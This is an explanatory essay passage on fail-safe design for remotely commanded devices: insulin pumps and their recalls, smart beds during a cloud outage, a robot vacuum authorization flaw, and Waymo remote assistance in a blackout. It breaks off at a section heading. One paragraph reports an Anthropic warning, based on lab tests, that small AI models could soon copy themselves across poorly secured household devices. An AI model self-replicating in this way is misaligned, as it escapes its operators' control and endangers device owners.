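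Denver7's *Xcel Energy asks customers in Colorado to cut back power use* describes the company's new "Energy Action Days", when it texts customers to ask them to use less electricity between 4 and 8 pm. Customers who don't cut back will pay more under Xcel's time-of-use prices, but they keep control of their thermostats. The requests also reach people who never joined a scheme. One customer who works from nine to five complained that these are the hours when she has to cook and do laundry. The fixed hours could also recreate the restart problem. If thousands of households program their thermostats to start cooling when the price drops at 8 pm, their air conditioners will all come on together, and Xcel will have no way to stagger them.

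## Automated insulin delivery

A thermostat that stores the end time of a power company's command can return to its owner's setting even if the connection fails. Some insulin systems use the same safeguard against much more dangerous errors. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it day and night. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause unconsciousness and death. Several hours without any can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, so an insulin pump can't be made safe just by turning it off, as a heater usually can.

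### How the closed loop works

In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading and chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it. The algorithm then uses later readings, which show the effect of that dose, to choose the next one. Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ+ software predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to the company's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*.

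The pump delivers insulin in two ways. Basal insulin flows slowly all the time, at a rate the patient and doctor have preset. A bolus is a larger dose that the pump gives at once, usually for a meal.

OpenAPS, an open-source project whose users build their own systems from existing pumps and sensors, has published its method in full. Every five minutes its original algorithm estimates where glucose will end up if nothing else changes:

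$$\text{eventual glucose} = \text{current glucose} - (\text{sensitivity} \times \text{active insulin})$$

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose. Active insulin is the amount the pump has delivered above or below the usual basal rate that has not yet taken effect. Suppose a sleeping woman has a glucose level of 170 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), a sensitivity of 50 and 0.4 units of active insulin. Her glucose should settle at 170 − (50 × 0.4) = 150. If her target is 110, she needs another (150 − 110) / 50 = 0.8 units. Her preset basal rate is 1 unit an hour, so the algorithm sets the pump to 2.6 units an hour for the next 30 minutes, which delivers the extra 0.8.

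Even fast-acting insulin takes more than an hour to reach its full effect. If the system delivers too much, it can stop the flow but cannot remove the insulin already in the user's body, so the user would have to eat sugar to compensate. An override protects the user only from further doses, so the limits on each dose have to be strict.

### Limits on what the algorithm can order

The original OpenAPS algorithm changes the basal rate for up to 30 minutes at a time and cannot give a bolus. Pumps limit the size of a single bolus but generally not how often one can follow another, so a program stuck repeating a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount of insulin. Repeating a basal rate command only restarts the timer and leaves the rate unchanged.

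The temporary rate also has a ceiling, the lowest of three values: the pump's own maximum, three times the highest preset rate of the day, and four times the current preset rate. For the woman in the example, whose preset rate is the same all day, the ceiling is at most 3 units an hour. OpenAPS chose these limits so that, even in the worst malfunction, a person could counteract the insulin by eating fast-acting carbohydrates. This safeguard depends on the person being awake or being woken by an alarm in time.

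A separate cap limits active insulin, because a moderate rate can still add up to too much over several hours. The cap is zero by default, so the system can cut insulin when glucose is heading too low and later restore what it withheld, but cannot add more. Users raise the cap themselves, and the woman must have done so for the algorithm to order her extra 0.8 units.

When data are missing or contradictory, for example when the calculation predicts low glucose but the level is rising, the algorithm returns the pump to the preset basal rate. If a reading is well below the target range and glucose is not already recovering, the algorithm stops all insulin for 30 minutes and renews the suspension until the level starts to rise.

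A later version gives small boluses after meals, because changes in the basal rate act too slowly to cover a high-carbohydrate meal. It first sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back to a safe level even if the person stops digesting the meal. It then checks the pump's history and the amount left in its reservoir to make sure it has counted every dose. Each small bolus is at most a third of the insulin the person needs, so if two controllers act at once by mistake, they deliver no more than two-thirds. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features*, the guide to a phone app that uses this method, describes a limit of half. Two controllers could then deliver the whole amount at once, which leaves no margin if the estimate of the insulin needed was too high.

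### A lost signal, minute by minute

Suppose the woman's controller loses contact with her pump just after it has ordered the higher rate:

| Time | What happens | Rate (units an hour) | Extra insulin so far (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The controller orders 2.6 units an hour for 30 minutes, and the pump confirms | 2.6 | 0 |
| 2:01 | Contact fails | 2.6 | 0.03 |
| 2:05 | A new reading arrives, but the controller cannot reach the pump | 2.6 | 0.13 |
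| 2:15 | The pump continues with the last order | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| 2:30 | The order lapses, and the pump returns to its preset rate | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 3:10 | Contact returns, and the controller reads the pump's history before it calculates again | 1.0 | 0.80 |

She receives only the 0.8 units the algorithm ordered. If the order had no end time and contact failed until 7:00, she would receive 8 extra units. At her sensitivity, that is enough to lower glucose by 400 mg/dL, more than twice her starting level of 170. An order to stop insulin also needs an end time, because without one the same failure would leave her without insulin for five hours.

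If the controller had stopped her insulin because of a real low, the end time would make the pump start again at 2:30 even if her glucose was still low. A longer stop would protect her better from that low but leave her without insulin for longer if the reading was wrong. Since the pump cannot distinguish a real low from a wrong reading, an alarm has to wake her.

If only the sensor fails, the controller can still reach the pump and cancel the higher rate early. Similarly, the Omnipod 5, a commercial pump that sticks to the skin, delivers no more than the preset basal rate after 20 minutes without sensor data and resumes full automation when a valid reading arrives, according to Innolitics's summary of its regulatory filing. Its algorithm runs on the pump itself, according to a clearance summary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025), so a lost phone does not have to interrupt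 the loop.

An automated pump can also give the wrong dose after a lost glucose signal returns. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes Tandem software that misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if the level was above 255 mg/dL just before or just after the gap. The pump could deliver too much insulin or too little as a result. Tandem told users to turn the automation off and let the pump follow its preset programme. The fault affected only 85 pumps of this model, but testers would not have found it if they had stopped the test when the signal disappeared.

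### What the parts must guarantee to one another

The sensor, the algorithm and the pump often come from different companies. The FDA has a separate class for each, so that one company's sensor can work with another's pump without the agency treating every combination as a new device. T1D Exchange, a diabetes research organisation, traces the sensor class to the authorisation of the Dexcom G6 and the controller class to the authorisation of Control-IQ in late 2019. Makers of similar products can now show that theirs match one already on the market, which is less work than a full approval.

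The controller calculates insulin doses. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), it may take readings only from a sensor in the interoperable class and send commands only to a pump in the matching class, unless the agency accepts an alternative. The controller's maker must specify the required sensor accuracy and pump performance, and ensure that the connected devices meet those standards.

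The devices must authenticate one another and share the information the others need, such as battery level, insulin left in the reservoir, remaining sensor life and any errors. The pump must confirm the commands it receives. The controller must keep working safely when data fall outside the expected limits, and must keep treatment safe when contact is lost or restored.

Alarms also require one component to guarantee that it will deliver another's warnings. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers a Medtronic algorithm that has no user interface and relies on the pump or a phone app to deliver its warnings. If the app fails to pass on a warning, the patient could sleep through low blood sugar even though the algorithm worked correctly.

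The controller must keep a record to help trace the cause of a fault. The record must include its commands, the confirmations it received, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Its maker also needs a plan that divides responsibility for complaints, injury reports and investigations among the companies involved. The plan does not determine who has to compensate an injured patient.

According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, certain versions of Tandem's pump software could deliver an unexpected automatic bolus when paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists 122,958 units. Tandem, which made both the pump and the algorithm, started the recall. Responsibility would be harder to settle if three different companies had made the pump, algorithm and sensor, and each part had met its own specification.

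### What trials have found

Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found that Control-IQ increased time in range by 11.75 percentage points, or about 2.8 hours a day. The reduction in daytime lows was too small to distinguish from chance, so the main benefit was less time with high glucose.

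The results also hold for very young children, who cannot manage their own treatment. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* includes a 2023 trial by Wadwa and colleagues of 102 children aged two to five. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with Control-IQ, and from 54.9% to 55.9% with standard care.

Two trials published in 2025 tested Control-IQ in other groups of patients. Tandem Diabetes Care reports that pregnant women with type 1 diabetes who used the system spent about three more hours a day in the stricter glucose range recommended for pregnancy. In a trial of more than 300 people with type 2 diabetes, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with the system and 0.3 without it. These figures come from the manufacturer's summaries, though both trials were randomised and appeared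 in leading medical journals.

The evidence for home-built systems is more limited. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop, another open-source system. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. The study had no comparison group, and people who build their own medical equipment are unusually motivated. Participants also had an already low average HbA1c of 6.8%, so they had less room to improve than most patients.

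*Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the design of the CREATE trial, which assigned people at random to control for differences in motivation. For 24 weeks at four sites in New Zealand, one group used an open-source algorithm running on a phone, while the other used a pump and a sensor without the automation. Burnside and colleagues reported in 2022 that the open-source group spent more of the day in the target glucose range. This is good evidence for the algorithm but weaker evidence for home-building, because the trial tested one system and not the variety that people assemble for themselves.

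### When a sensor, an app or a battery fails

Trial staff check the equipment and help with problems. Recalls show what happens when far more people use these devices without that help. Companies report injuries associated with a fault, but the fault may not have caused every injury, and the reports don't include how many people used the device without trouble. The totals below therefore can't be used to rank products.

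The most serious case, described in the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, involved FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that gave readings below the true level. By 7 January 2026 their maker, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. The notice does not separate people on automated systems from those who chose their own doses, but the fault is dangerous for both. If a sensor steadily reports 65 when the true level is 250, an algorithm will withhold insulin from someone who urgently needs it. OpenAPS's caps do not prevent this, because they limit only how much insulin the system can add. Its rule for missing data does not apply, because the data are present and consistent. The person has to notice that the reading doesn't match how they feel and check it with a drop of blood.

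Tandem's t:connect phone app, which could display information from the t:slim X2 pump and control some of its functions, caused a different failure. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that the app repeatedly crashed and restarted. This increased Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By 15 April 2024, Tandem had received 224 reports of injury and none of death. It had issued a corrected version in March, but some batteries continued to drain, and another fix followed in August.

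The app could stop insulin delivery without having permission to do so, by draining the pump's battery. Least privilege should therefore limit an app's use of shared resources as well as the commands it can send. A pump could limit how much radio traffic it accepts from an app and, when the battery runs low, stop responding to the app before it stops delivering insulin.

Safety features caused several of the other failures. *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (American College of Physicians, 2025) reported a speaker fault in some t:slim X2 pumps that could stop insulin delivery, with 700 adverse events and 59 injuries. Software in the screenless Tandem Mobi wrongly detected a motor failure and stopped the insulin, and MedTech Dive reported four serious injuries from it.

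A much larger recall of Mobi pumps followed in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), the pumps could falsely detect a blockage in the insulin line. They then sounded an alarm and stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

A pump can reasonably stop delivery when its line is really blocked, since the insulin isn't reaching the body and built-up pressure could later release it all at once. If the alarm is false, stopping harms the user by cutting off insulin that would have reached them. The pump could pause briefly, test the line again and resume the preset rate if insulin flows normally. Its maker would have to show that this doesn't release a dangerous dose after a real blockage.

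Mechanical faults can also give the algorithm false data. In 2026 Insulet, the maker of Omnipod, issued a correction covering about 7 million pods, some of which had a small tear in the tube just above the skin. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports 24 serious adverse events and no deaths. If insulin leaks out, the pump still records it as delivered. An algorithm that relies on this record will count the lost insulin as active and may withhold a dose the person needs.

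### What remains with the person

Most automated systems still rely on users to report meals. A person who eats 60 grams of carbohydrate usually has to enter that amount and approve a bolus, because glucose can rise faster than a correction based on sensor readings can take effect. If someone forgets, Control-IQ+ can give an automatic correction, but only after glucose has started to rise. Sensor readings also can't predict exercise, so Omnipod 5 users can turn on an activity setting, which reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL.

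Some patients can use fully automatic systems, which do not require them to enter meals. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial with 26 adults who needed dialysis. They spent 52.8% of their time in the target glucose range with such a system and 37.7% with their usual treatment. This is a clear improvement, but they were still out of range almost half the time. One participant had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running.

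That case shows why turning off the automation is not always the safer choice. A user needs two overrides. One returns the pump to its preset rate, as in the recall over gaps in sensor data, and suits a person who no longer trusts the algorithm. The other stops all insulin, which may be right during a severe low but becomes dangerous if the person forgets to restart the pump. The stop should therefore expire like any other command, after a warning, unless the person renews it.

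People also have to answer alarms. If a pump stops for a false blockage and waits for a reply, someone who sleeps through the alarm at one in the morning may go six hours without insulin. It is unclear how many of the 1,248 injuries followed unanswered alarms, since some people may have answered each one promptly and still become ill because the pump kept stopping. People who get frequent false alarms can also learn to dismiss a real one, much as the participants in Yan's experiment approved too many requests.

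Where a user acknowledges an alarm also matters. According to Innolitics, the Mobi can flash, sound and vibrate, but its users acknowledge alarms in the phone app. If the phone is in another room or has a flat battery, they must fetch or charge it before they can respond. A button on the pump would avoid this. OpenAPS also uploads data when it has an internet connection, so that a relative can see a problem and call, but treatment cannot depend on the relative being awake.

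### Should people be free to build their own?

OpenAPS began because its users did not want to wait for companies to offer automation. They argue that a system they can inspect is safer than one they have to trust. The original OpenAPS algorithm uses the same settings and simple arithmetic that patients use to work out their own doses, so a patient can check why the pump changed its rate at 3 am. The project also claims that its system is safer and more effective than an ordinary pump, but that is its own assessment.

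The recalls support part of this argument, since approved products have also had serious software faults. But a manufacturer can warn its users when it finds one. Tandem contacted the owners of the 85 affected pumps by phone within a day of starting that recall. An open-source project may not know who is running its software, which version they have or which pump they use. The FDA's rule also requires clinical data, tests with ordinary users, training and records of critical events. Volunteers can provide some of these, but nobody is accountable if they don't.

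When the FDA authorised the first interoperable controller, it warned that someone could exploit security flaws and cause a wrong dose, according to MobiHealthNews. OpenAPS says its community will keep reverse-engineering pumps until manufacturers provide access. Pumps that can be controlled without the manufacturer's help may also accept commands from strangers.

Manufacturers could reduce this conflict by giving patients a secure way to connect a controller of their choice. The patient would authorise the controller with a button on the pump. The pump would limit the total insulin delivered per hour, whether as basal insulin or repeated boluses, and return to its preset rate when a command lapsed. These safeguards would protect people from a faulty algorithm, whether commercial or home-made. They could not protect against a false low reading, so a home-built system would still need a reliable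 sensor and a user who checks it.

With those limits in place, adults should be allowed to build their own systems, because a home-built insulin system, unlike a thermostat override during a power shortage, mainly endangers the person who chose it. That reason does not apply to young children, whose parents make the choice. The case for a tested system is much stronger for them, especially now that trials have shown that commercial systems work from the age of two.

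## Beds and robot vacuums that depend on the manufacturer's cloud

An Omnipod 5 can keep adjusting insulin after its user loses the phone, because the algorithm runs on the pump. Many household devices do much simpler tasks but cannot do them without the manufacturer's servers. In October 2025 a cloud outage left owners of Eight Sleep beds unable to control them. In February 2026 the owner of a DJI robot vacuum found that he could reach thousands of other people's vacuums. In both products the app's commands went through the company's servers, so owners depended on those servers to stay running and to check who was sending commands.

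### A night of stuck beds

Eight Sleep's Pod is a mattress cover, priced from about $2,000, that heats or cools the sleeper. Its temperature ranges from 55 to 110°F (13 to 43°C), and it can raise the sleeper into different positions, according to Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage*. When someone turned the temperature down in the app, the command went to servers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and then back to a bed perhaps a metre from the phone. The company had provided no way to change these settings offline, according to an article from The Verge copied in Boorghani's *Eight Sleep adds ‘outage mode’ to smart beds*.

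The outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, or 2:48 am on the 20th in New York. Amazon attributed it to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several processes finishes first (InfoQ, 2025). The fault was in the system that manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an Amazon database. Other programs could no longer find the database, and services that relied on it failed too. The database recovered in under three hours, but the failures it set off took much longer to clear. Meetpateltech's summary of Amazon's report, in *AWS Service Disruption in US-EAST-1 Region*, gives a total of about 14.5 hours, while ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) measured more than 15.

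404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some sleepers could not turn off the heat, others could not lower a bed that was holding them upright, and one woman unplugged her bed. Slashdot also reports flashing lights and unexpected alarms, and says that all the beds were working again by Monday evening. Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised and said that the outage had affected "some of our users" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), so the number of affected beds is unknown.

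Unplugging the bed stops the heat but does not lower a raised base, so the two functions need different safe states. If the bed loses its cloud connection, the heat could follow a schedule stored in the bed and then switch off, much as an insulin pump returns to its preset rate when a command expires. The base should stay where it is, because a bed that moves by itself could trap a child's arm. The sleeper needs a way to lower it without the cloud.

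### What Eight Sleep added

Within two days the company began rolling out Backup Mode, which lets the app control the bed directly over Bluetooth. According to Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof*, people can turn the bed on or off, change the temperature and silence an alarm. They can put the base in any position if their Wi-Fi fails but the cloud still works, but during a cloud outage they can only flatten it. The bed stores its sensor data and uploads it when the service returns.

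Autopilot, the subscription software that adjusts the bed during the night, stops in Backup Mode. Eight Sleep says that detecting sleep phases takes heavy computing on its servers, and that the software cannot safely adjust the bed without it. The ordinary bedtime schedule also stops, which is harder to justify because a schedule needs only a clock and a short list of times and temperatures, and both could be built into the bed.

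Another weakness is that the mode does not always start automatically. A bed switches to it after five minutes without Wi-Fi, but in a cloud outage, Eight Sleep's incident response team has to enable it for the affected beds. A sleeper who is too hot at 3 am therefore has to wait for staff to notice the outage and for their instruction to reach the bed while other parts of the system are down. The bed could instead switch automatically after five minutes without reaching the servers. Leaving Bluetooth control on every night would be simpler still, and owners would discover any fault in it before they depended on it.

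Backup Mode also requires a charged phone. The OOLER, a competing bed-cooling unit, has power and temperature buttons on the unit itself. Its maker, Sleepme, keeps the Bluetooth radio off until someone holds down the power button for five seconds, and first-time pairing attempts expire after a minute. A neighbour therefore cannot pair a phone through the bedroom wall unless someone holds down the button first.

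### How one customer reached thousands of vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal built an app, with the help of an AI coding assistant, to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. When the app contacted DJI's servers, they treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Digitpatrox's copy of an article from The Verge, describes a demonstration for The Verge's reporter on 10 February. Within nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. The total passed 10,000 devices when it included DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

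The messages included each vacuum's serial number, the room it was cleaning and the obstacles it had encountered. Given only the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, Azdoufal correctly reported that it was in the living room with 80% of its battery left, then produced an accurate floor plan of the home. Internet addresses also revealed roughly where each vacuum was.

The evidence for access to live video, sound and steering is less direct. Azdoufal said he had tested these with a friend, but DJI restricted them before the demonstration, and he could not drive the colleague's vacuum or see through its camera. He did show the reporter his own vacuum's video without entering the PIN meant to protect it. DJI acknowledged that the flaw could have allowed strangers to watch live video.

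DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company found the problem in late January during a routine review, and that two outside researchers reported it afterwards. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. DJI installed a first fix on 8 February but missed some of its servers, and fixed the rest on 10 February. About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that it had already resolved the issue. By the next morning, Azdoufal could no longer reach any vacuum, including his own.

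DJI attributed nearly all the activity it found to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions", and reported no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. This is reassuring, but it rests on the company's own investigation. In 2024, hackers used similar access to Ecovacs vacuums to chase pets and shout racist abuse through the speakers.

### A valid customer who was not the owner

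DJI's servers authenticated Azdoufal correctly, since he was a real customer with a real credential, but they failed to check his permissions. Three requests show where that second check matters:

| Request | Valid customer? | Owner of this vacuum? | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger without an account asks for a floor plan | No | No | Refuse |
| Azdoufal starts his own vacuum | Yes | Yes | Accept |
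| Azdoufal asks for another home's floor plan | Yes | No | Refuse |

A server that makes only the first check cannot distinguish the second request from the third. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains that the vacuums exchange messages with their owners through channels on a central server. Each customer should be able to open only the channels for their own devices, but the server did not enforce that limit once Azdoufal had logged in.

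Giving every device its own credential is a common remedy for this kind of exposure, but it helps only if the server ties each credential to one device and rejects it for any other. A thief who steals one credential then gets access to only one device. Azdoufal was already using a credential that belonged to his own vacuum, so a separate credential alone would not have prevented his access.

Encrypting the connection to the servers did not help either. DJI pointed out that the Romo had always done this, which prevents eavesdroppers from reading messages on the way. But the server could still read the messages, and it passed them on to the wrong customer. With end-to-end encryption, only the owner's phone can decrypt the vacuum's video, even if the server sends it to someone else. In *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, DJI now promises this for the Romo, along with explicit consent for remote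 viewing.

The device also needs to check the commands it receives. During setup, the owner could press a button on the vacuum to register a phone, and the vacuum would then accept only commands that carried that phone's digital signature. The cloud could still deliver a command the owner sent from the office, but a server error that mixed up two customers could not make the vacuum move. An owner who lost the phone would have to register a new one at the vacuum, because DJI's support staff could not do it remotely.

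### Limits on accounts and updates

DJI relied on the ownership check alone, and a crude limit on the number of devices per account could have contained the damage when that check failed. Azdoufal's app found about 12 devices a second. Most households have one or two robot vacuums, so a limit of ten would have stopped the app within the first second and alerted DJI's staff. The limit has to run separately from the ownership check, or one programming error could disable both. A hotel with 200 vacuums would have to apply for a higher limit, but that is a small burden compared with exposing thousands of homes.

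Manufacturers need limits too, because a software update is in effect a command to every device at once. Suppose a company updates 100 of its 10,000 vacuums on the first day, 1,000 more on the second and the rest on the third. If the update is faulty and the staff notice within a day, 100 vacuums stop working instead of 10,000. Eight Sleep also introduced Backup Mode gradually, which was sensible for new software that controls heat and moving parts.

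Updating the vacuums in stages delays security fixes. If burglars are already exploiting the flaw that an update fixes, 9,900 vacuums remain vulnerable on the first day and 8,900 on the second. In that case, the company could shorten the stages to a few hours and block the attack at its servers in the meantime. It should also test every server and a sample of devices before announcing that the problem is solved, which would have caught DJI's incomplete repair.

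The right limit also depends on what the command does. If a fault makes beds overheat, Eight Sleep should be able to turn off the heat in all of them at once. It has no such reason to raise every bed together, so its software should not allow it. Likewise, DJI may need to stop all its vacuums, but no employee needs to switch on thousands of cameras. The system can require two employees to approve each of the few fleet-wide commands that remain. For other kinds of devices, even a general stop can be dangerous. If a whole robotaxi fleet stopped, for instance, the cars would block the roads.

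### What local control would cost

The cloud made DJI's repair much easier because the company could change its own servers without owners having to do anything. If each vacuum had checked permissions itself and the check had been faulty, DJI would have had to update thousands of machines, some of them switched off or disconnected. Devices that owners keep offline for privacy are the hardest to update.

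An unrepaired device may also soon face more capable attackers. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small AI models might be months away from copying themselves across poorly secured devices. It based the warning on laboratory tests and an extrapolation of recent progress. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that the tests did not show this happening on real household devices, and Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that only one of the open-weight models tested, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process.

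Some owners will also miss the remote features without a cloud connection. DJI plans a Local Data Mode for the Romo 2, which it launched in September 2026. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* expects the mode in the last quarter of the year and explains that it cuts the app's internet connection, so photos and videos cannot reach outside servers. Owners could not use the vacuum's camera to check on the dog from work while the mode is on. TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum* presents the mode as a response to the February exposure, while Engadget suggests that DJI may also have an American ban on foreign robots in mind.

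An all-or-nothing switch makes owners choose between privacy and convenience more often than they need to. A vacuum could clean, avoid furniture and return to its charger using a map stored on board, and contact the cloud only when its owner wants to use it remotely. Current products would have to change to work this way. Keller observes in *Unauthorised persons had access to new DJI vacuum robots* that today's robot vacuums can hardly operate without the cloud.

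Local control also costs manufacturers money for buttons, memory and testing, and it may make subscriptions harder to enforce. Eight Sleep charges at least $17 a month for Autopilot, and a company whose servers handle every command can easily cut off a customer who stops paying. Eight Sleep could protect that income by charging for the sleep analysis and leaving the temperature controls free.

Any bed that can heat or lift a sleeping person should have an off button and a way to flatten it that both work without the internet. The parts are cheap compared with a $2,000 mattress cover. A manufacturer might reasonably doubt that one 15-hour outage, less than 0.2% of a year, justifies the expense, but home internet connections fail too, and the outage becomes permanent if the company closes. A vacuum that stops cleaning during an outage does much less harm, so its designers should spend first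 on making sure that only its owner can control it.

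## Waymo robotaxis that ask for help and must obey the police

A driverless taxi has to obey strangers as well as its owner, such as a police officer directing traffic or a firefighter who needs a lane cleared, whereas a robot vacuum should take commands only from its owner. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. In December 2025 its cars blocked junctions in San Francisco while they waited for staff to respond to their requests for help. In November 2026 California banned them from freeways after three cars drove into a closed work zone and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic.

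### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, remote workers advise a car without steering it directly. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request to a pool of agents. One of them replies with information or a suggested path, then returns to the pool to wait for a request from any other car. Nobody watches a particular car throughout its trip. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car can use or reject the advice.

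Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, works in a similar way. It told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot steer a truck remotely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's letter in the same collection describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The agent's suggestion was sensible when it was sent, but the car had more recent information.

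Network delay is the main reason to leave the driving to the car. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and 250 milliseconds between a car and its centres in the Philippines. At 30 mph, a car covers more than three metres in 250 milliseconds. A remote driver would see the road late, need time to react, and then wait for the steering command to reach the car.

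Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can move it forward at 2 mph to get it out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training.

About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time that month for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This is enough if each car needs help rarely and at different times from the others, but a power cut makes hundreds of them request help at once.

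### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

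Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and at least three cars hindered emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The authority also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the area affected by the outage between noon and 11 pm.

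The city's emergency department also had to wait for help as crews tried to clear the streets. It called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. In January its representative told the utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Even a small number matters, because a patient can die during a 40-minute wait for an ambulance.

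Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo describes only a backlog of requests. Both may have contributed. The cause matters because hiring more agents would shorten a backlog but would not help a car that cannot reach them.

### How a backlog of questions forms

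The strain on a pool of agents depends on how much work arrives and how many people share it:

$$\text{load} = \frac{\text{requests per minute} \times \text{minutes per answer}}{\text{agents on duty}}$$

If the load is above 1, requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them. Suppose 800 cars are driving through the blackout, each sends a request every five minutes, and each answer takes half a minute. Every minute, the cars then send 160 requests, which take 80 minutes of work to answer. With 70 agents, the load is 80/70, or about 1.14. The agents can answer only 140 requests a minute, so the backlog at first grows by 20 a minute. With half as many cars, the load would be 0.57 and hardly any car would wait, which may be why Waymo's precaution had worked in smaller outages.

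The five minutes and the half-minute are assumptions. Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars ask for help, and says only that the average time to an answer is "a matter of seconds". The figure of 70 agents comes from Waymo's letter of February 2026, so the number on duty in December may have differed, and those agents also had to serve other cities. The figure of 800 cars is close to the 829 in Waymo's filing, but those 829 may not all have been in the area at the same time.

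The backlog also stops growing eventually, because a waiting car doesn't drive up to new junctions and ask about them. The table shows where it levels off if each car asks again after a fixed time on the move:

| Driving time between questions | Time per answer | Load at the start | Cars waiting for an agent | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 1.14 | 30 | 13 seconds |
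| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 2.29 | 380 | 5.4 minutes |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 5.71 | 590 | 4.2 minutes |

A load slightly above 1 is therefore only a nuisance. But if agents need a minute for each answer instead of half a minute, perhaps because the junctions are full of confused drivers, almost half the cars end up stopped. The stopped cars make the junctions harder to cross, which can make each answer take even longer.

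The known figures suggest the real requests were fewer and the answers slower than in this example. Over the 11 hours that Waymo's filing covers, 7,000 crossings average about 11 a minute, far below the example's 160. The requests may have bunched, and cars may also have sent requests about things other than signals. Waymo sends each request only to an agent certified to handle it, so fewer than 70 people may have been available. Twenty requests a minute would fully occupy 70 agents if each answer took three and a half minutes, but only ten if each took half a minute.

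Waymo's records could show which of these happened. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its cars drive, partly because the cars resolve most questions themselves before an agent replies. That may be true on an ordinary day, but in a blackout the number of requests determines how many cars stop in the road. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) criticised a "stunning lack of transparency" across the industry about remote assistance.

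### What a car should do while it waits

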